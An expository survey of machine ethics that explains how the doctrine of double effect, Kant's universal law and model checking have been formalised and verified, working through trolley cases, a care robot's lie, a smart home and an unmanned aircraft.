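The two cases differ only on the condition about means. In the switch case, if the program sets "one_dies" to false while the agent still throws the switch, the five survive, because their survival depends only on the switch. The one person's death is therefore a side effect. In the push case, setting "man_dies" to false makes "five_die" true, so the man's death is a but-for cause of the five surviving, and the push is impermissible. The other conditions give the same result in both cases, because both actions have a utility of 0, both agents intend only to save the five, and the direct consequences add up to 4 in each case.

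The positive values for survival matter more in the double effect test than in the utilitarian one. If the modeller counted only deaths, throwing the switch would still score better than refraining, at −1 against −5. But it would have no good consequence for the agent to intend, so it would fail the doctrine.

A robot that may not push also needs a rule for whether it may do nothing. Lindner and colleagues mark double effect as "not applicable" to refraining, because refraining has no direct consequences in their models, but they call refraining permissible when they discuss the switch case. The formal checks also test each action separately. If there were a second side track with two people on it, diverting the trolley there would pass all five conditions, with a total of 5 − 2 = 3, even though diverting it to the first side track would kill only one person. Philosophical versions often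 rule this out. In the New Catholic Encyclopedia's version, an agent must obtain the good effect without the bad one if possible, and Michael Walzer argued that agents must accept some extra risk or burden to reduce the harm.

### Three ways to detect a harmful means

HERA's check is sensitive to how finely the modeller divides up the events. Strictly speaking, the man's body stops the trolley, and his death contributes nothing. A more careful model of the push would be:

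```
man_hit  := push
man_dies := man_hit
five_die := not man_hit
```

If the program now sets "man_dies" to false, the trolley still hits the man and the five still survive, so his death has become a side effect. If "man_hit" has a utility of 0, the push passes all five conditions, and a more accurate causal model has reversed the verdict. The modeller can reasonably restore the prohibition by giving "man_hit" a negative value, but has to notice the problem first. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Some harms are so close to the agent's means that it is unclear whether the agent intends them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that no clear solution has emerged.

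Small changes to the formula can matter too. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) restates HERA's check for a system called Juno and requires that every effect of a harmful consequence also be harmful. Taken literally, this would forbid throwing the switch if the death on the side track had even one neutral effect in the model, such as an entry in an accident log.

But-for causation also gives odd results when a harm would have happened anyway. In another of Lindner and colleagues' examples, an overloaded boat is about to sink with four people aboard, and the crew can save three of them by throwing the biggest person into the sea. That person would drown in either case, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death, and the double-effect test permits it. Berreby and colleagues make the same objection with an example in which Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock while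 Billy stands ready to break it if she doesn't. The bottle would have broken without her, but she is surely responsible for breaking it.

They instead follow the chain of events that actually took place. They use the event calculus, a logic that describes how events change what is true over time, and run it in answer set programming. Each event has preconditions and effects. One event causes another if both occur and the first produces a precondition of the second, directly or through intermediate steps. Prevention is harder to define because the prevented event never happens. Roughly, one event prevents another if it removes something the second needed, everything else the second needed was in place, and the second does not occur.

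In the push case, the agent puts the man on section 2 of the main track, and the train starts from section 0 and hits him. The crash kills him and stops the train, which prevents a crash with the five people on section 4. A rule forbids any action that causes an undesirable event that prevents another undesirable event. In the switch case, the switch itself prevents the crash with the five. The crash on the side track comes later and prevents nothing, so the rule does not apply. The problem of closeness doesn't arise in this program because a single event, the crash, both kills the man and stops the train. It could arise if a programmer represented the man's death and the stopping of the train as separate events.

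Berreby and colleagues' 2017 framework lets programmers exchange one moral theory for another, but its rule for double effect covers only harms that cause something good, not harms that prevent something bad. When it weighs good effects against bad ones, it counts only events that the action causes. Applied to the 2015 description of the trolley problem, these rules would forbid the switch as well as the push, because they count the death the action causes but not the five lives it saves. To include those lives, the programmer would have to add the rescue as a separate event. *Event-Based and Scenario-Based Causality for Computational Ethics* (Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2018) continues the group's work on defining causation.

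*On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (Govindarajulu and Bringsjord, 2017) also describes events with the event calculus, but tests whether a harm is a means by deleting every formula that mentions a person or object involved in it. If the benefit no longer follows, the harm was a means to it. Without the man on the bridge, the trolley reaches the people on the track, so his death was a means. The death of the person on the side track was not, because switching the trolley would save the others even if that person were absent. The test gives the same verdict even if the programmer represents the man's death separately from the impact, since both involve him.

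However, deleting everything about a person can remove too much. Suppose the switch works only because the worker on the side track unlocked it earlier. Deleting the worker also deletes the unlocking, so the worker's death looks like a means of saving the others. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their definition is "far from perfect", and warn of a similar problem when the harm and the benefit involve the same object.

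### Where the intentions come from

In HERA, the modeller writes the agent's intentions by hand. If the modeller of the push case lists only the push and the rescue, the agent passes the check for bad intentions. If the modeller also lists "man_dies", on the view that anyone who uses a death as a means must intend it, the agent fails that check too.

Berreby and colleagues avoid the choice by equating intending an event with using it as a means, so a single set of rules covers both conditions. The program therefore needs no information about the agent's mind, but it cannot represent an agent who diverts the trolley out of hatred for the person on the side track.

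Govindarajulu and Bringsjord treat intention as a separate fact about the agent. They imagine two self-driving cars that must each hit either a human or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one of the cars has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so whenever it can. The situation, values and available actions are the same for both cars, but only the car without this intention complies with the doctrine. Intentions can't be computed from values alone, because someone may value winning a million dollars very highly but not intend to win it because they know how unlikely that is.

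Their logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, therefore has operators for what an agent knows, believes, desires, intends and ought to do. They argue that simpler logics handle such states badly. Suppose Moe owns the knife, and an agent knows that the killer is the owner of the knife but doesn't know that Moe is the killer. If "knows" is an ordinary predicate, the program may substitute "Moe" for "the owner of the knife" and derive that the agent does know that Moe is the killer, which contradicts the assumption. They raise this objection against the 2015 program of Berreby and colleagues, but that program has no operators for knowledge or intention and so never makes this mistake.

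In the trolley simulations, the program derives the agent's intention from a duty in its knowledge base to save the people on the main track. Because the agent knows its situation and believes it has this duty, the logic implies that it intends to save them. Nothing implies that it intends to kill the man on the bridge, so pushing him passes the check for bad intentions and fails only the check on means. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that ideally the agent would work out the duty from more basic premises, but they point out that experimenters also tell human subjects explicitly to save the people.

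They hope to apply the doctrine of double effect to systems that other people have built. This requires access to a system's intentions and prohibitions, and they consider getting that access impossible for a complete black box. Such a system could report its intentions in words, but the check would then depend on its honesty.

### How values change the verdict

Both tests also depend on what the modeller counts as good or bad. One of Lindner and colleagues' examples closely resembles the case of Ms Lee and her sedative. A care robot falsely tells the elderly Mr Smith that it will go to the junkyard unless it can motivate him. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. If the false belief is valued at −1 and his health at +5, the utilitarian test permits the lie and forbids refraining from it. Double effect forbids the lie, because the false belief is the means to his health. If the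 modeller attaches the −1 to the lie itself, the lie fails the condition that the act must not be bad in itself. Berreby and colleagues classify pushing as harmless in itself, unlike lying or stealing. If they had classified it as bad, their program would have forbidden the push without any causal reasoning.

Their 2017 framework shows the influence of values most clearly. In its example, a doctor must choose among three experimental treatments for a disease, and the program evaluates each one's effects on 100 patients. Under treatment Gamma, 30 of the 50 cured patients survive only because they receive organs from the 30 who die. The program first measures good by helpfulness, so a cure counts for a treatment and a death counts against it. It then measures good by respect for the right to life, so every patient the treatment does not kill counts in its favour, including those it does not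 cure.

| Treatment | Cured | Killed | Permitted by utilitarian test (helpfulness) | Permitted by double effect (helpfulness) | Permitted by utilitarian test (right to life) | Permitted by double effect (right to life) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 15 | 20 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beta | 30 | 25 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gamma | 50 | 30 | Yes | No | No | No |

When the measure changes, the utilitarian test switches from the treatment that kills the most patients to the one that kills the fewest, although the medical facts and the test itself stay the same. The double effect test rejects Gamma under both measures because Gamma uses some patients' deaths to cure others. But its verdict on Alpha also changes with the measure, because Alpha's deaths outnumber the cures but not the survivors.

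### What the researchers ran

| | HERA | Event calculus in ASP (2015) | Deontic cognitive event calculus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoner | Checks formulas against a model | Answer set solver | Theorem prover |
| Representation of time | None | Discrete steps | Discrete steps |
| Test for a means | Set the harm to false | Follow the chain of events | Remove the people harmed |
| Source of intentions | The modeller lists them | Using a means counts as intending it | Derived from a stated duty |
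| Trolley cases | Switch, one against five | Both, one against five | Both, one against two |
| Published timings | None | None | Yes |

Lindner and colleagues applied HERA's principles to the switch, the boat and the lie, and built the library into a robot called IMMANUEL that explains its verdicts aloud. The same principles can be applied to any situation modelled in the right format. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extends such tests from single actions to whole plans and studies how hard the tests are to compute.

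Berreby and colleagues put the switch and the bridge into one scenario and required the agent to choose exactly one of the two actions. The solver returned a single answer set, in which the agent throws the switch. Turning off the rule that excludes impermissible actions let them inspect the push as well. When they swapped the numbers of people on the two tracks, the switch became impermissible too. In their published output for the switch, the train is on both tracks after the first step, because the switch has moved it to the side track while the ordinary rule for running trains has moved it along the main one. A priority then stops it from continuing on the main track. The program reaches the expected verdict despite passing through a physically impossible state, so a correct verdict is weak evidence that the underlying causal model is correct.

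When Govindarajulu and Bringsjord timed their program, they used two people on the main track instead of five, and noted that any number above one would work. Each death has a value of −1, and the net benefit must exceed 0.5. If preventing two deaths counts as a gain of 2, the net benefit is 2 − 1 = 1, so the action passes.

| Step | Switch | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Formulas in the knowledge base | 39 | 38 |
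| Simulating the case without the action | 0.591 s | 0.602 s |
| Simulating the case with the action | 1.116 s | 0.801 s |
| Checking for a harmful means | 0.49 s | 0.055 s |

Checking the prohibitions and intentions took another 0.57 seconds for both cases together, bringing the whole experiment to a little over four seconds, even with very small knowledge bases. That is fast enough for a demonstration, but perhaps not for a vehicle about to crash. The program also leaves out a condition that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord consider part of the doctrine, that the agent would rather not be in a situation where it must cause the harm. They found this too difficult to formalise. Their logic also had no way to handle uncertainty. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, later sketched an algorithm to automate some of the proofs.

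### What the programmers supplied by hand

None of these programs had to find out what was happening on the tracks. For the trolley verdict, a programmer supplied four things:

- The causal links, such as the fact that a man's body stops a trolley. Lindner and colleagues name the need to engineer these models as a limitation of HERA, and *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) adds that the agent cannot revise them when it learns something new or enters a different environment.
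- The intentions, or a rule or duty that determines them. Joshua Knobe's experiments suggest that people are more likely to call a result intentional if they disapprove of it. A programmer who already thinks the push is wrong may therefore write a bad intention into the model, and the test will return the programmer's own opinion.
- The values, including the decision that every life counts equally, that survival counts as a positive good and that pushing is harmless in itself.
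- The complete list of actions. Berreby and colleagues' program offers only the switch and the push, and doing nothing is not on the list. If the switch were missing, as it is in the original push case, the program would have no answer set and could not even tell the agent to stand still. Nor could any of the three systems recommend shouting a warning or pulling an emergency brake unless somebody had listed it.

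## Testing maxims against Kant's universal law

The hospital codes required someone to write out the duties, and the trolley cases required someone to put a value on each outcome. Immanuel Kant's Formula of Universal Law seems to require neither. It allows people to act on a maxim, or principle of action, only if they can at the same time "will that it should become a universal law". According to Korsgaard's *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, Kant also framed the test as imagining one's maxim as a law of nature in a world one belongs to. The formula names no forbidden actions, and if a program could apply it, a single principle would cover every situation and designers would not have to list duties in advance.

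### The lying promise

A maxim has three parts in the analysis that Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, takes from the philosopher Onora O'Neill: the circumstances, the act and the goal. In the standard example, someone short of money considers borrowing some with a false promise to repay it. The test goes like this:

1. The maxim is "When I need money, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, in order to get money".
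2. As a universal law, it becomes "Everyone who needs money falsely promises to repay a loan".
3. Lenders notice that such promises are worthless and stop lending.
4. From 2 and 3, a false promise gets nobody any money in this world.
5. From 1, the borrower makes the false promise as a way of getting money.
6. The borrower therefore wills a world where false promises do not work, and at the same time relies on one working there. This is a contradiction, so it is wrong to act on the maxim.

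The test does not depend on whether the borrower would like living in such a world, which is why Olson (2026) distinguishes it from the Golden Rule in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*.

Philosophers disagree about which kind of contradiction matters. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the act would be impossible in a world where everyone followed it. A false promise fails because promising would cease to exist. This test works only for acts that depend on a convention, since killing remains possible however many people do it. On the practical reading, which Korsgaard defends, a maxim fails if everyone acting on it would defeat its goal. Singh's example is a mother who kills her crying children so that she can sleep. If all mothers did this, she could not count on being alive to sleep, because her own mother might have killed her as an infant. On a third reading, the contradiction is a conflict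 with purposes that all rational agents supposedly have. Singh and Olson both formalise the practical reading.

### What makes the test hard to mechanise

Powers (2006), in *Prospects for a Kantian Machine*, considered three ways a machine might test a maxim against Kant's universal law. It could check for mere consistency, deducing actions directly from facts. It could imitate commonsense reasoning with a non-monotonic logic, in which a new fact can withdraw an earlier conclusion. Or it could look for coherence, much as people revise their beliefs when a new one does not fit.

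A consistency check alone does very little, because its verdict depends on which facts the machine may use. "Everyone who needs money makes false promises" contains no contradiction until somebody adds the fact about lenders in line 3. Kant himself added premises. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, describes how Kant condemned suicide from self-love by claiming that the purpose of self-love is to further life. Powers pointed out that principles of this kind generally hold but have exceptions, so a machine would need non-monotonic reasoning to apply them. For example, even Kant might have allowed people to give up their lives to save those they love. Powers also objected that the formula only identifies what is forbidden, not what is obligatory or permissible.

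The machine also needs information about how specific a maxim should be, a problem that Singh credits Powers with identifying. Bad maxims can pass if they are too detailed. For example, Singh says that a maxim of lying for easy money wrongly passes if it applies only to people called John Doe. Objecting that lenders in the imagined world would learn to distrust people called John Doe requires another claim about lenders.

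Harmless maxims can fail the test too. *False Negatives of the Categorical Imperative* (2015) discusses "I'll withdraw all my savings on April 15th", which fails, presumably because banks could not pay everybody on the same day. It proposes rewording such maxims, for instance by adding a condition. Choosing the right wording may require social knowledge, as another of Singh's examples shows. Critics say the formula forbids a man to marry a man because sexual reproduction would stop if all men did so. Kantians reply that he is marrying because he loves his partner, not because he is a man. To choose the better wording, a program would have to know that people generally marry for love.

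### Hooker and Kim's generalization principle

In 2018, Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, proposed a version in quantified modal logic. Their aim was to avoid relying on moral intuitions, which they consider inconsistent even among professional ethicists. In place of maxims they use action plans of the form C ⇒ A, where A is an action and C lists the reasons that the agent regards as sufficient for it. An agent a's plan is generalizable only if

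```
◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )
```

P means "it is physically possible that", not "it is permitted that". ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The agent must be able to rationally believe that everyone could adopt the plan while the agent's own reasons still applied and the agent still acted on them.

Suppose a customer steals a watch from an open display because the customer wants a new one and can get away with stealing it. If everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system, and the customer could no longer get away with it. The formula is false, so the theft is wrong. Lying whenever it is convenient also fails, because if everyone did so, nobody would believe the lies.

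Hooker and Kim deal with over-specific maxims by requiring a plan to be as general as the agent's actual reasoning. In their example, an ambulance driver without a patient uses the siren to avoid being late for a meeting with the boss. A plan that specifies the boss and the heavy traffic passes the test, because this situation is rare and drivers could get away with using their sirens even if all of them did so. But the same driver would also use the siren to collect children from day care on time. The real plan is therefore to use the siren whenever punctuality is important, the siren is needed and the driver can get away with it. This plan fails, since the city would crack down if every ambulance driver followed it.

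The rule works only if somebody can find out what the agent would do in other situations. It also permits a driver to misuse the siren for the boss if the driver really would misuse it only for the boss. Hooker and Kim have a human programmer identify the plans and apply the principle. They say this requires human judgment "only in matters of fact", but the facts include other people's reactions and the programmer's own reasons.

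### Singh's proof-assistant version

Singh put the practical reading into Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks proofs and can search for them. The starting point was an existing Isabelle version of Carmo and Jones's logic of conditional obligation, to which Singh added about 100 lines of code. For a maxim M with circumstances C, act A and goal G:

- An agent wills M if the agent does A whenever C holds.
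- M is effective for an agent if G comes about exactly when the agent wills M.
- M is not universalizable if it is ineffective when everyone wills it.

The Formula of Universal Law then becomes an axiom:

```
∀M ∀s ( well_formed(M, s) → ( not_universalizable(M, s) → prohibited(M, s) ) )
```

| Case | Assumptions supplied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lying | The goal requires somebody to believe the lie; if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody believes it | Prohibited |
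| Joking | The goal does not require anybody to believe the story | Permissible |
| Lying to a murderer about where the victim is | The murderer believes the answer; people do not believe what they take to be a lie; if everyone adopts a maxim, people expect others to act on it | Permissible |

The last case is an old objection to Kant, and Singh follows Korsgaard's answer to it. A murderer who asks for the victim has to hide the reason for asking, so the maxim is to lie to a liar. The assumptions were too weak to produce a prohibition, and Singh notes that the proof of permissibility does not use them.

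Singh found that the axiom is inconsistent unless it is limited to "well-formed" maxims, which excludes those whose circumstances already contain the act or the goal, such as "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast". But the published definition is too strict, because it requires ¬(C → G) and ¬(C → A(s)) to hold in every world. An ordinary conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second false, so a maxim is well-formed only if in every world the circumstances hold, the goal is not reached and the agent does not act. Such an agent never wills the maxim, so "everyone wills it" is never true and the maxim counts as not universalizable. The axiom therefore prohibits every well-formed maxim, including jokes, and the proof that joking is permissible succeeds only because its assumptions cannot all be true under the axiom. Singh presumably meant that C does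 not guarantee G or the act in every world, which is a much weaker condition. A proof assistant cannot detect this kind of mismatch between a definition and its intended meaning, because it checks only the steps of the proof.

Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant. One requires that obligations never contradict each other, and another that the system can prohibit natural acts such as killing. The new version passes all eight, Moshe Kroy's 1976 formalisation passes two, and the underlying logic alone passes none. These results are weak evidence of faithfulness, because Singh used the same tests to develop the system, and an axiom that prohibits too much will easily pass a test of whether it can prohibit something.

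### The Formula of the Universal Law Logic

Olson's logic, published in April 2026, leaves the circumstances out of the maxim so that nobody can tailor them. What remains is an act and a purpose, such as "Karli makes Jan a false promise in order to have money to travel". To universalise this, the logic replaces Karli with everyone who has the same purpose and Jan with some person or other. The central rule is:

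```
Γ ⊢ Perm(M)  exactly when  Γ, Wills(a, UL(M)) ∧ Wills(a, M) ⊬ ⊥
```

A maxim M is permissible if no contradiction (⊥) follows from the background facts (Γ) when the agent wills both M and its universal law, UL(M). A maxim that can't be proved permissible is impermissible by default. Other rules describe a rational will. An agent who wills something also wills whatever follows from it, never wills both a thing and its opposite, treats their act as a cause of their purpose, and must be alive to will anything.

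| Act and purpose | Background facts supplied | Result in the imagined world | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| False promise, for travel money | Someone else wants travel money; promises bring money only if people believe them; people believe them only if nobody makes false ones | The promise brings no money | Impermissible |
| Murdering a rival candidate, for a secure job | Someone else wants the same job; the murder secures it only if nobody murders the murderer | The job is not secure | Impermissible |
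| Never helping anyone, for leisure | Everyone wants leisure; nobody can live without some help | The agent is not alive | Impermissible |
| Cutting a willing patient, to save their life | None stated | The surgery still works | Permissible |

Olson proves the first three verdicts on paper and argues informally for the verdict on the surgeon. The surgeon case is meant to show an advantage of Kant's test over a plain rule against harm, which would need an exception for surgery.

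The proof about promises doesn't need the universal law. The third background fact implies that one false promise anywhere destroys everyone's trust. Karli's own promise would do that, so willing her maxim leads to the contradiction whatever other people do. Real trust survives occasional lies, a point Olson credits to Powers. Olson plans to add quantifiers for "few" and "most", and the proof would then need an estimate of how much lying lenders tolerate.

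The third case addresses Powers's complaint that the formula only forbids actions. Since it is impermissible never to help anyone, the logic derives that Karli must help somebody at some point. But every duty in this logic includes the purpose of its maxim, so the exact duty derived is to help somebody in order to have leisure time.

Olson acknowledges that the logic assumes maxims are properly worded. If the input were that Karli "destroys a collection of cells" rather than murders Jan, the logic might permit the act. A prover can establish a prohibition by finding a contradiction, but to establish a permission it must show that none exists. No program can do this in every case for first-order logic, which Olson's logic includes.

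### Test propositions

Singh argues that Kantian ethics needs much less knowledge than consequentialism, because a maxim has the same form whether the act affects one person or a million. This makes maxims easier to write down, but the assumption that nobody would believe a lie if everyone told it is a prediction about how a whole population would react.

In *Taking Principles Seriously*, Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) make the need for such predictions explicit. They keep the generalization principle and use it to derive a "test proposition" for each action plan, a factual claim that must be true if the plan is to be ethical. They derive the proposition by logic, then use evidence, perhaps gathered with machine learning, to determine whether it is true. They separate these steps to avoid inferring what people ought to do from what people do or approve of.

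For the stolen watch, the test proposition is that a thief can rationally believe that getting away with the theft is possible even if everybody steals in the same circumstances. Kim and colleagues suggest asking shop owners how they would respond to widespread theft. They also consider a plan for an ambulance, possibly self-driving, to use its siren and lights whenever this would shorten the trip. The test proposition is that these could still save time if all ambulances used them on every trip. If most drivers would then ignore them, the plan is unethical. They add that people may expect different conduct from machines than from humans, which could change the result.

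Such evidence is hard to get. Shop owners can describe what they think they would do, but nobody has observed a world where everyone steals. Kim and colleagues do not say how many drivers would have to ignore the siren for the proposition to count as false. McDonald doubted that a machine could make these judgments, because it would have to imagine a world where everyone follows the maxim and decide what is rational to believe about it. McDonald was writing about the AI of 2022, and current language models can at least describe such a world when asked.

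McDonald's other objection, which does not depend on the technology, is that the principle of Kim and colleagues rules out only plans that could not work if everyone adopted them. Kant granted that a world where everyone ignores people in need is possible, but argued that nobody could rationally will it. The principle therefore fails to rule out ignoring people in need, while Olson's logic rules it out by adding the fact that nobody can live without help.

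Whether a maxim passes can depend on a single fact, as with the lie to Ms Lee about her sedative. The robot's maxim might be "When a patient refuses a sedative, I will say it is a vitamin, so that she takes it". If all carers did this and patients found out, patients would stop believing what carers said about their tablets, and the maxim would fail. On a ward where patients cannot remember what they have heard, the lie might keep working, and the maxim would pass. If the knowledge base contains nothing about how patients react, Olson's logic yields no contradiction and permits the lie. Hooker and Kim's principle also permits it, because without evidence to the contrary, it is not irrational to believe that the lie would still work.

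## Verifying and explaining a system's moral verdicts

The two main benefits claimed for top-down systems are predictable behaviour and traceable verdicts, though both claims need some qualification. These benefits depend on the machine following a decision procedure that its designers chose, instead of rewriting it as it learns.

A system can be predictable in this sense even if no one can foresee each of its decisions. The programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its individual moves, but they had good reason to expect moves that led towards winning positions. Predictability is also a matter of degree. Some moral theories are too demanding to compute exactly, so a program may follow a simpler procedure that approximates the theory. People who know the theory can predict the machine fairly well if the procedure almost always agrees with it, but not if the two agree only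 half the time.

People may also be unable to follow every decision of a large, complex system, even if they designed all its parts, although it is still easier to follow than a system that keeps updating its own algorithms. Somebody also has to inspect the results, since programmers could write a procedure that favours their own interests.

### The smart home that would not evacuate

Even a very small system can surprise the people who wrote its rules. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* describes a smart home that ran on Juno, a reimplementation of HERA, and followed the doctrine of double effect. The home could turn on the lights and tell people to evacuate. Its model included these equations:

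```
people_can_see     := lights_on or daylight
people_leave_house := evacuation_attempt and people_can_see
people_are_safe    := people_leave_house or not danger_in_house
```

The designers gave the lights a value of −1, because they use electricity, and people's safety a value of 10. They expected the home to turn on the lights and start an evacuation if a fire broke out at night. But the program ruled this out because having the lights on counted as a harm, and people could reach safety only by means of that harm.

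Each line of the smart home example looks sensible on its own, but its designers missed what the lines jointly implied. This is a good counterexample to the suggestion, made by some machine ethicists, that no further verification is necessary once the people affected by a system have read its rules and values and "signed off" on them. The designers could not agree on a satisfactory repair at first. They now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights, which would make it a side effect of the rescue rather than a means to it.

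### How model checking works

Model checking is a way to find such surprises before anyone depends on the system. A model checker is a program that explores everything a system could do within a model of the system and its surroundings. It works like this:

1. Engineers describe the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A state records whatever can vary, such as the agent's beliefs and goals. Some tools run the agent's own program instead of a separate description.
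2. The engineers specify what the surroundings can do. Wherever more than one thing could happen, such as a fire by day or a fire at night, the model branches.
3. They write the requirement as a formula. For the smart home it could be □(fire → evacuate), where □ means "in every state the system can reach".
4. The checker follows one branch until it ends or returns to a state it has already visited, then goes back and tries another.
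5. If the checker finds a state where the formula is false, it reports the path that led there, called a counterexample. If it visits every reachable state and finds none, the formula is true of the model.

The designers of the smart home tried to verify one such requirement, that the home would always evacuate in a fire, whatever the time of day. The requirement fails on the branch with a fire and no daylight. Ordinary testing would reveal the fault only if somebody thought to test a fire at night.

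The number of combinations to check can grow very quickly. *Specifying Agent Ethics* also describes a robot that intercepts people who are walking towards danger and ranks its possible tasks by Asimov's three laws. Comparing two tasks under a law has three possible results: one is better, the other is better, or they are equal. For the check, a simulated environment supplied every combination of these results. Three tasks form three pairs, and comparing each pair under three laws makes nine comparisons and 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. A fourth task would raise this to about 387 million. Costantini (2020), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, lists this "state explosion" among the known limits of model checking.

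The check of the Asimov robot succeeded for two and three tasks. It showed, for instance, that the robot selected a task that violated the third law, which tells it to protect itself, only if every other task violated the first or second law.

### The unmanned aircraft

The best-known application is to the unmanned aircraft with ranked principles, discussed earlier in the dispute over implicit and explicit agents. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) used model checking to show that the agent controlling the aircraft chooses the most ethical plan available "to the best of its beliefs". The agent makes the high-level decisions, and conventional control software flies the aircraft.

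*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, a 2013 paper by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, shows how the ranking works in an earlier prototype. In normal operation the aircraft follows plans that comply with the Rules of the Air. The ethical reasoning starts only when the agent has no plan left or its plan has failed. The agent then requests new options from a separate planner, which labels each one with the ethical concerns it might violate. Each concern has a rank, with higher numbers for worse violations.

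The agent compares the worst violation of each plan and prefers the plan whose worst violation has the lower rank. If the two are equally bad, it prefers the plan with fewer violations at the highest rank where the plans differ. Dennis and colleagues drew up three scenarios after talking to a retired fast-jet navigator and a private pilot:

| Scenario | Options, with the ranks of the concerns they violate | Choice |
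|---|---|---|
| The brakes fail on the runway | Turn left and risk the aircraft (1) and the runway lights (2); turn right and risk the aircraft (1) and a person (3); continue and risk hitting a manned aircraft (4) | Turn left |
| Another aircraft approaches head-on, and turning right has not helped | Turn left, against the rules (2); return to base and risk hitting an aircraft (4); make an emergency landing, which breaks a low-flying rule (2) and risks hitting objects on the ground (3) and an aircraft (4) | Turn left, and if that fails, return to base |
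| Fuel runs low | Land near power lines (4, 3, 2, 1); land in a field with people (5, 2); land on an empty road (4, 2) | Land on the road |

They ran the model checker on the second scenario and allowed the other aircraft to appear or disappear at any moment, so that the checker covered every order in which the plans could succeed or fail. They proved four properties, one for each concern c:

```
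□( B concern(c) → B others_violate(L) )
```

B means "the agent believes that", and L is a list of c and concerns at least as serious. In words, whenever the agent believes that its chosen plan violates c, it believes that every untried plan violates a concern at least as serious. Each proof took between 21 and 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These four properties do not guarantee that the agent always picks the best plan. Suppose after turning left failed, the agent made an emergency landing without first trying to return to base. Returning to base and landing both risk hitting an aircraft, so all four properties would still hold, even though landing also breaks a rule and endangers objects on the ground. Dennis and colleagues say engineers can use further properties of the same kind to establish that the agent always chooses the most ethical option.

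The 2016 work included an emergency landing scenario with four possible sites: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. The checker went through every combination of available sites and confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if no empty field was available.

### What the proofs assume

The proofs about the aircraft depend on several assumptions that the model checker does not examine:

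- The planner labels every option correctly. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, note that the agent relies on outside components to identify which actions conflict with which principles. In the 2013 prototype, the programmers wrote the options and labels for each scenario by hand.
- The designers know every context in advance, and the aircraft is in only one at a time. A context here is a phase of flight, such as lining up or cruising.
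- The aircraft's ordinary plans are ethical because they comply with the Rules of the Air.
- A plan either violates a concern or does not. The agent ignores how serious or how likely the violation is, so a remote risk of hitting a person counts as much as near certainty.

Most of the moral judgment goes into the planner's labels. Once somebody has established that a plan endangers people and that endangering people is worse than damaging property, comparing the plan with others is simple. The engineers verified the component that makes this comparison, so their verification does not cover the harder judgments it depends on.

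The properties also concern what the agent believes. In the brake-failure program, the agent concludes that all is well if it has no belief that the brakes have failed. If a sensor misses the failure, the agent will carry on with its take-off without violating any of the properties. The proof therefore establishes what the agent tries to do given its beliefs, not what the aircraft does. Charisi and colleagues point out that there are many ways to turn continuous sensor readings into the true-or-false statements a reasoner needs, so an error can enter before the reasoning starts.

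The ranking can also be wrong. The code printed for the brake failure gives the ranks in reverse, with 4 for damaging the unmanned aircraft and 1 for hitting the manned one. An agent that followed those numbers would continue straight towards the manned aircraft. This is presumably a misprint, since Dennis and colleagues report that the agent turned left. But a proof that the agent obeys its ranks would succeed with either set of numbers. Properties that name the concerns, like the four above, would expose the reversal, because engineers restate the intended order when they write them. They would not reveal a mistake in the order the engineers intended.

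Engineers call the first kind of check verification, which tests whether a system meets its requirements. Validation tests whether those requirements are what people want. *Specifying Agent Ethics* places scenario checks, such as the one on landing sites, closer to validation, because somebody first decides the right answer and then sees whether the chosen principles produce it. This works well when the right answer is obvious, as with an empty field, but it does not settle a dilemma about which people disagree.

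Costantini adds two practical problems. The first is that engineers often have to translate an agent by hand into the model checker's language, with no guarantee that the translation is correct. Dennis and colleagues largely avoided this by checking the agent's own program, though they had to add beliefs to it to do so. The second is that a proof made before deployment may no longer apply if the agent later learns new rules or meets other agents that the designers did not foresee. Costantini proposes that agents also check selected conditions while they run and take a prepared countermeasure if one fails, but the designer still has to think of those conditions.

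### From a proof to an explanation

A derivation can also serve as an explanation. Suppose that the robot at Ms Lee's bedside has these facts and rules:

- F1: Ms Lee is a patient.
- F2: The tablet is a sedative and not a vitamin.
- F3: Action A is telling Ms Lee that the tablet is a vitamin.
- F4: Ms Lee will believe what the robot tells her.
- R1: If an action tells people something false and they will believe it, the action deceives them.
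- R2: If an action deceives a patient who has not agreed to this beforehand, the action is forbidden.

The reasoner derives the verdict in three steps:

1. A deceives Ms Lee, from F2, F3, F4 and R1.
2. Ms Lee has not agreed to this, because the knowledge base has no record that she did.
3. A is forbidden, from F1, lines 1 and 2, and R2.

A program can answer "Why was this forbidden?" by working backwards from the last line of the proof, putting "because" between each conclusion and its grounds. The result might be: "Telling Ms Lee that the tablet is a vitamin is forbidden because it would deceive a patient who has not agreed to this. It would deceive her because the tablet is a sedative and she would believe the robot." Someone who wants less detail can stop after the first sentence. Costantini considers it easy to convert proofs into ordinary language in this way.

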